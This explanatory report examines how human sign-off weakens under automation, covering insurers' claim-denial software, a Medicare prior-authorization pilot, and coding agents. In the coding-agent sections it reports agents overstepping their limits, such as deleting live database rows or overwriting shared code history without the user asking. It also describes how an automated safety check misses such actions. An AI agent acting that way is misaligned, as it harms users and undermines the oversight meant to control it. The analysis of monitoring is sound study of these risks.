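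Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. In an August 2026 filing, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, they argue that members paid premiums for a claims review that the company replaced with nH Predict.

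Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites the news site STAT's reporting on internal naviHealth documents. According to that reporting, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied only to the average across many patients, it would have discouraged staff from disagreeing with the software.

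UnitedHealth denies the allegations. A spokesperson for its Optum division said that nH Predict only helps inform families and providers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial but denies nearly every other substantive allegation.

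The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The judge dismissed most of the original claims but let two contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't show that the software caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

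In that March order, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how its AI Review Board had overseen the tool, and how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff. The company did not have to disclose the source code. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them represent other members as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than five years after Lokken's rehabilitation.

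### Reading the appeal figures

The widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appeals against the denials succeeded. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would review the other 99,800. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100%.

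| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | About 90% | About 2 |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% | About 100 |
| Cigna's PxDx | 5% (the company's own estimate) | Unknown | Unknown |

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the appeal success rate higher than the true error rate. Some appeals may succeed because the doctor sends in a document that was missing when the insurer made a first decision that may have been reasonable. On the other hand, someone who is 91 and recovering from a fracture may be too ill to appeal even a clearly wrong decision.

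A high success rate for appeals is still a warning that an insurer should investigate. The Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites a government inspector general's finding this year that 95% of appeals over post-hospital care in Medicare Advantage succeeded. A bank would probably revise a credit model if it found that its loan officers were right in 95% of the cases where they overrode it. An insurer has less reason to make such a change, because each wrongful denial that nobody appeals saves it money.

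### Why the review stopped working

Automation bias explains little of what happened at Cigna. According to the former employees, Cigna's medical directors never saw the patient's records, so even a skeptical doctor could not have found a mistake without departing from the normal procedure. The doctors who missed planted errors in draft replies, by contrast, had the information they needed to catch them.

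Cigna's own estimates show why it would have been reluctant to slow the doctors down. In 2014, when it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test, it calculated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $300, reviewing all those claims would have cost $5.3 million, so the denials would have saved money only if doctors skipped a proper review for most of them.

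Appeals would not have reduced the saving much. At the 5% rate Cigna expected, about 890 of the 17,800 patients would appeal, and even if they all won, the company would keep about 95% of the saving. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, said that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny everything and see which claims come back.

Managers also measured speed. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have fallen far behind colleagues on that scorecard, and there is no report that the doctor would have received any credit for the extra review. naviHealth allegedly went further by setting a target that rewarded staff for agreeing with the prediction.

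### Medicare pays reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization, which is approval before a service is provided. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the pilot one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the program's history. WISeR covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain.

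One technology company handles the prior authorization requests in each state. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) explains that a doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient or face a review afterwards. The company may use AI to assess the request and should answer within three days. A human clinician has to review every denial.

CMS pays each company a share of the savings from requests that don't end in a paid claim. The share can be as high as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. The company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. CMS pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so their pay doesn't depend on the outcome.

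CMS believes this arrangement encourages companies to get decisions right the first time, and says it will remove companies with deficient denials or cut their pay, according to DLA Piper (2026). But records that EFF obtained by suing the agency show that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

A company that earned 20% of the savings on a $1,000 treatment would get nothing for an approval and $200 for a denial that stood. If patients appealed and won as often as in Medicare Advantage, it would lose the $200 in about one case in ten and average $181 per denial. The largest quality penalty would lower that to about $163. A company that cared only about money would deny nearly every doubtful request, unless it feared removal from the program. The clinicians who review denials offer real protection only if the company can't pressure them to agree.

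*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, the program's first months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. It accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix Health, in Washington, which had denied more requests than it approved, according to EFF. The warning letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed, but a report from the Office of Sen. Cantwell cites a survey in which Washington hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks for approvals that used to take about two.

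Innovaccer, in Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS would not delay, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. That was a sensible default, because a wrongful denial can leave someone in pain, which is worse than wasting money on a wrongful approval. Testing the software on old requests first would have been better, and would have given CMS an error rate before any patient depended on the system.

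The first study of WISeR's effects, published in JAMA in October, compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, doctors in those states gave 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the drop. The decline in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

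The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. If doctors were still learning how to complete the requests, part of the early drop had little to do with medical need. Some doctors may also have stopped offering a treatment because of the paperwork. No clinician at the company would review those cases, since nobody submitted a request.

The Government Accountability Office concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that leaves the program running expires on December 11, so Congress could still stop the program in the next spending bill.

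### Proving that a person decided

Legislators have mostly responded by insisting on human judgment. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a growing body of state legislation that presses insurers to show that AI complements their clinicians' work. Such rules are hard to enforce because every PxDx denial already had a doctor's approval. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" would struggle to comply with state law. But a regulator would need evidence of how the doctors worked, and the public learned about the 1.2 seconds only because journalists obtained internal records. The EU's oversight duties set no minimum time per case, so a regulator there would face the same difficulty.

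Federal rules now require Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of insurer to publish their approval rates, denial rates and response times. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that the figures combine all medical services except drugs. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests in 2025, according to *Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's. An overall rate like this can hide a large change in one kind of care. If 5,000 of an insurer's 100,000 requests were for rehabilitation and it doubled its denial rate for them from 10% to 20%, its overall rate would rise only from 12% to 12.5%. The response times measure how long patients waited for a decision, so a case listed at three days may have had only one second of a doctor's attention.

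A regulator could learn much more from a log of whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long. Very short times would prove that no real review took place. Longer times would be weaker evidence that one did, because an insurer could tell its doctors to keep each file open for three minutes. The regulator would also need to know how often decisions were wrong, including those nobody appealed.

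Independent doctors could estimate how many denials are wrong by rereading a random sample. If they judged 80 of 400 to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between 16% and 24%. At 15 minutes per file, this would take 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 denials. Without such records, enforcing a rule that a human must decide depends on leaks and lawsuits, and the UnitedHealth case shows how slow a lawsuit can be. CMS could start with WISeR by requiring the logs as a condition of payment and paying for completed reviews instead of savings.

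Muney objected that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine. That is a reasonable argument for letting software refuse some claims openly, as Medicare and Medicaid already do when a claim has the wrong code, but a poor one for putting a doctor's name on a medical judgment no doctor has made. If a $350 test isn't worth the cost of a proper review, the insurer can pay for the test without one, as Cigna once did.

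## Software companies approving what coding agents do

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, for example to install a program, delete a folder or send a file to a server. Software companies usually have people check this work at two points. While the agent is running, the developer who started it approves or rejects its commands one at a time. When it has finished, a colleague reviews the code before the company merges it into the shared version of the program. Unlike Cigna's medical directors, who signed denials without seeing the patients' files, developers can see every command and every line of code. But an agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day and write code faster than anyone can read it, so checking all of its work is difficult.

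### How people answer permission prompts

The best data on commands come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its Manual mode, the agent stops for the developer's approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the internet. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a typical prompt, which requests permission to run a program's tests. The developer can approve the command, approve it and turn off future prompts for it, or refuse.

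Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The figure in March was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it changes anything.

Neither figure measures how often users catch serious problems. The 3% of actions that users refuse is probably well above the share that are dangerous, so users probably refuse most of these actions for other reasons, such as preferring a different tool. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may have spotted a serious mistake or may just want a simpler design.

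Users' settings are clearer evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Many users had already stopped approving commands themselves before Anthropic changed anything.

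### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To measure the detection rate, Anthropic planted an error, as researchers had done with doctors and draft replies. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

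Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures can be used to calculate how often the two checks agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
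| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Using both checks together would therefore have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. If a company's developers behave like these testers, keeping the prompts as a backup would stop few of the commands that the automated check misses.

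Testers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts, barely less than that 5%, so by then the testers were hardly telling dangerous commands from safe ones. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster and may have been overrepresented among the testers who saw the dangerous command late.

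### Limits of the vendor's own test

Anthropic paid for this study of its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent run without interruption. The company reports that users who adopted auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes. US bank regulators would not treat a study like this as independent validation.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, and would know the project well enough to notice an odd command. But the testers knew someone was judging their work, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a harmful command in real work can look like a sensible next step. The detection rate in real work could be well above or below 13.6%, though it would have to be several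 times higher to match auto mode.

Auto mode did somewhat worse on real cases. For its March test, Anthropic collected 52 agent actions from its employees' sessions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode allowed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused the command, so people do sometimes catch such actions. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions.

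In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code. The person who wrote the request has an advantage over an automated check because they know what they meant, but only if they read the approval prompt.

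Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used Manual mode for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its share would be lower even if it allowed just as much harm.

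Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves, and wrote in March that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review. Because testers missed six of every seven dangerous commands, this advice makes more sense for a developer who judges one database change a week than for one who is on the 51st prompt of the afternoon. But testers missed about five in six even early in a session, so fewer prompts will not make people careful by themselves. A company that follows the advice could test its reviewers by planting a few dangerous commands.

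### Three tiers of actions

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts the agent's actions into three tiers and sends only the last one to the automated check.

| Tier | Examples | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only actions | Opening a file, searching the code | None |
| Edits in the project folder | Rewriting a function, adding a test | None; the developer can inspect and undo the edit later |
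| Everything else | Running most commands, fetching a web page, changing files elsewhere | Automated check |

The tiers mostly depend on how easily an action can be undone. Developers normally use version control, software that keeps earlier versions of their files, so they can undo an edit more easily than they can restore a deleted cloud database. The American and Canadian governments assign a tier to a whole system or use, but Claude Code assigns one to every action. If the agent opened 40 files, made ten edits and ran five commands to fix a bug, only the five commands would need a check. This seems a better use of limited attention than treating all 55 actions alike, whether a person or a program does the checking.

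The middle tier is less safe than it looks because a developer can undo a bad edit only after noticing it. A developer could correct a wrong formula in a payroll program in seconds, but the program would keep producing wrong payslips until someone noticed the error. Letting agents make these edits without approval is reasonable only if somebody reviews the code before the company uses it.

### Changing the default

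Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on March 24 and opened it to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Large organizations had to opt in at first, but by November auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic. Organizations that use the company's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, and administrators at other organizations can switch auto mode off.

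Under the new default, the developer monitors the agent and can intervene, instead of approving each action. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the developer for approval.

Anthropic measured the human check before replacing it, as Amsterdam had done with its caseworkers. Auto mode is almost certainly safer for users who had switched the prompts off or approved everything. It may be worse for the careful minority, and in March Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. Those users can keep Manual mode, but new users now start without prompts and may never find out whether they would have reviewed actions carefully.

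### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Approving commands protects the computer and the systems connected to it, but does little to show whether the finished code is good. Most companies rely on code review to judge the code's quality. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code. A colleague reads it, comments on problems and approves it, and then someone merges it.

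*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-written, and the average developer submitted about twice as many as in early 2025.

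The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive human review, with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
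| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

In the remaining human reviews, the reviewer approved the code without writing anything. The share of pull requests approved this way stayed at about half. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
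| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more code in total than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled.

A reviewer who silently approves a ten-line change may have read it closely and had nothing to add, and half of the pull requests got only a silent approval even before the AI mandate. The silent approvals look more like a result of too little time than of automation bias, or too much trust in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

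The waiting times support that explanation. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took at least 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company brought its overall times back down by letting more code bypass the queue, and late in the study it let software approve some pull requests outright. A limit on each reviewer's workload would have forced managers to choose between slower releases and less review. The target counted only merged pull requests, so review decreased without anyone having to make that choice openly.

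### What reverts miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if people were checking less and the code was getting worse. He and colleagues also looked at whether the author of a change submitted a bug fix to the same part of the company's code within a week. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix after an AI-written change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier.

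This is decent evidence that quality did not collapse. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Suppose a developer merges code that rounds sales tax incorrectly, and an accountant finds the discrepancy four months later. By then a lot of other code depends on the faulty part, so an engineer corrects the formula in a new pull request instead of reverting the original change. The company records no revert, even though the error cost customers money for four months. A security hole that no attacker has found yet would not appear in the figures either, nor would code that works but is hard to maintain.

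He and colleagues estimate that developers who used AI as heavily as was usual in April 2026 submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall and 1.4 times as many reverts. The researchers had no records of the bugs themselves, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults, which would be a benefit of AI, or new ones that AI had introduced.

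The number of failures can also grow while the share of changes that fail stays the same. If two in every 100 changes fail badly enough to be reverted, a company that merges 310 changes instead of 100 has about six failures instead of two. The number matters because customers notice how often the service breaks.

A more optimistic interpretation is that the large cut in substantive review let few additional serious faults through, since more faults should have led to more reverts. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what human reviewers would have caught, or perhaps human review had never caught many serious faults. But the study can't rule out that faults got through and haven't been found yet. It also covers only one company, which was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of it. A company with older code or fewer automated checks might have had a much worse result.

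### Review in open-source projects

Human attention is scarce in open-source projects too, where anyone can read the code and often the record of its review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI, and a person had helped review the remaining 16%.

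Human-written code got little more human review than agent-written code. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a human took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Maintainers may also read a change without recording a review.

Instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones. Giving instructions can involve careful judgment, but a developer can also paste in an error message and ask for a fix without reading the code. A manager who counts every human comment as oversight would overestimate how much checking people do.

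Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use, both in early 2024 and in 2026. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. The share of code that people review can therefore stay high while the attention they give each line falls by half or more. Some of the drop could be harmless, for instance if software now catches formatting problems.

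### When software reviews the code

A strong argument for automated code review is that it can handle a high volume of code. Software does not tire after 50 pull requests, and at the company He and colleagues studied, it covered more code than human reviewers ever had. Anthropic's experiment also shows that an automated check can easily outperform people at some kinds of approval.

Code review is harder than approving commands, however. An automated check on a command has to determine whether one action is dangerous and whether the user wanted it. A code reviewer also has to judge whether a change does what the company needs, which can depend on a regulation or a customer conversation that isn't mentioned in the code. If one AI model writes the code from a vague request and a similar model reviews it, both may make the same error in interpreting the request. The 84% measures only coverage,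 and the study gives no detection rate for automated or human reviewers.

Code review also teaches people how the program works. If nobody has read the code, nobody may know where to look when it fails. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore. He wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that AI models drive.

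Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to deal with this in AI laboratories. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to stop developing or releasing anything that depended on that work until they could. The audit would test whether people understand the work, which clicking an approval button doesn't show, and auditing a sample would take far less time than reading every line. It would still miss many bugs, because an engineer can understand a design and overlook a mistake in one line of the code.

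Companies that want a person to approve every change have to enforce that rule in their own systems. By default, Claude Code in auto mode won't merge a pull request that no human has approved, but Anthropic now lets it send code straight to a project's main version without a pull request, unless the project's settings prevent it. Auto mode's default rules blocked this in March. Even if a company strictly enforces its rule, a reviewer could still approve a change without comment.

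### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon was adding human review after several failures of its shopping site. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as incomplete, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

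Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it did not require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. In a statement, it called reports of new approval requirements false and said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

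*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes contrary evidence. The Financial Times reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the note before the meeting. CNBC obtained a message in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. This meant 90 days of temporary measures for about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

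The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Amazon could have added checks to its most critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, without requiring senior approval specifically for AI-assisted changes. The public evidence does not settle whether managers ever planned the senior-approval rule, and there is none on whether either measure reduced outages.

Extra checks on critical systems would be a better policy than extra checks on AI-assisted changes. Where AI helps with nearly all code, the latter would cover nearly everything, including corrections to a help page, and senior engineers would soon run out of time for reviews. If six junior engineers each submitted ten changes a week and a proper review took 20 minutes, their senior colleague would spend 20 hours a week on reviews. If AI doubled their output, reviews would take 40 hours. The senior engineer would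 probably start approving changes without comment, as reviewers did at the company that doubled its output.

More review might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to AI, because a second engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date. Correcting the wiki page could have helped more than requiring another approval.
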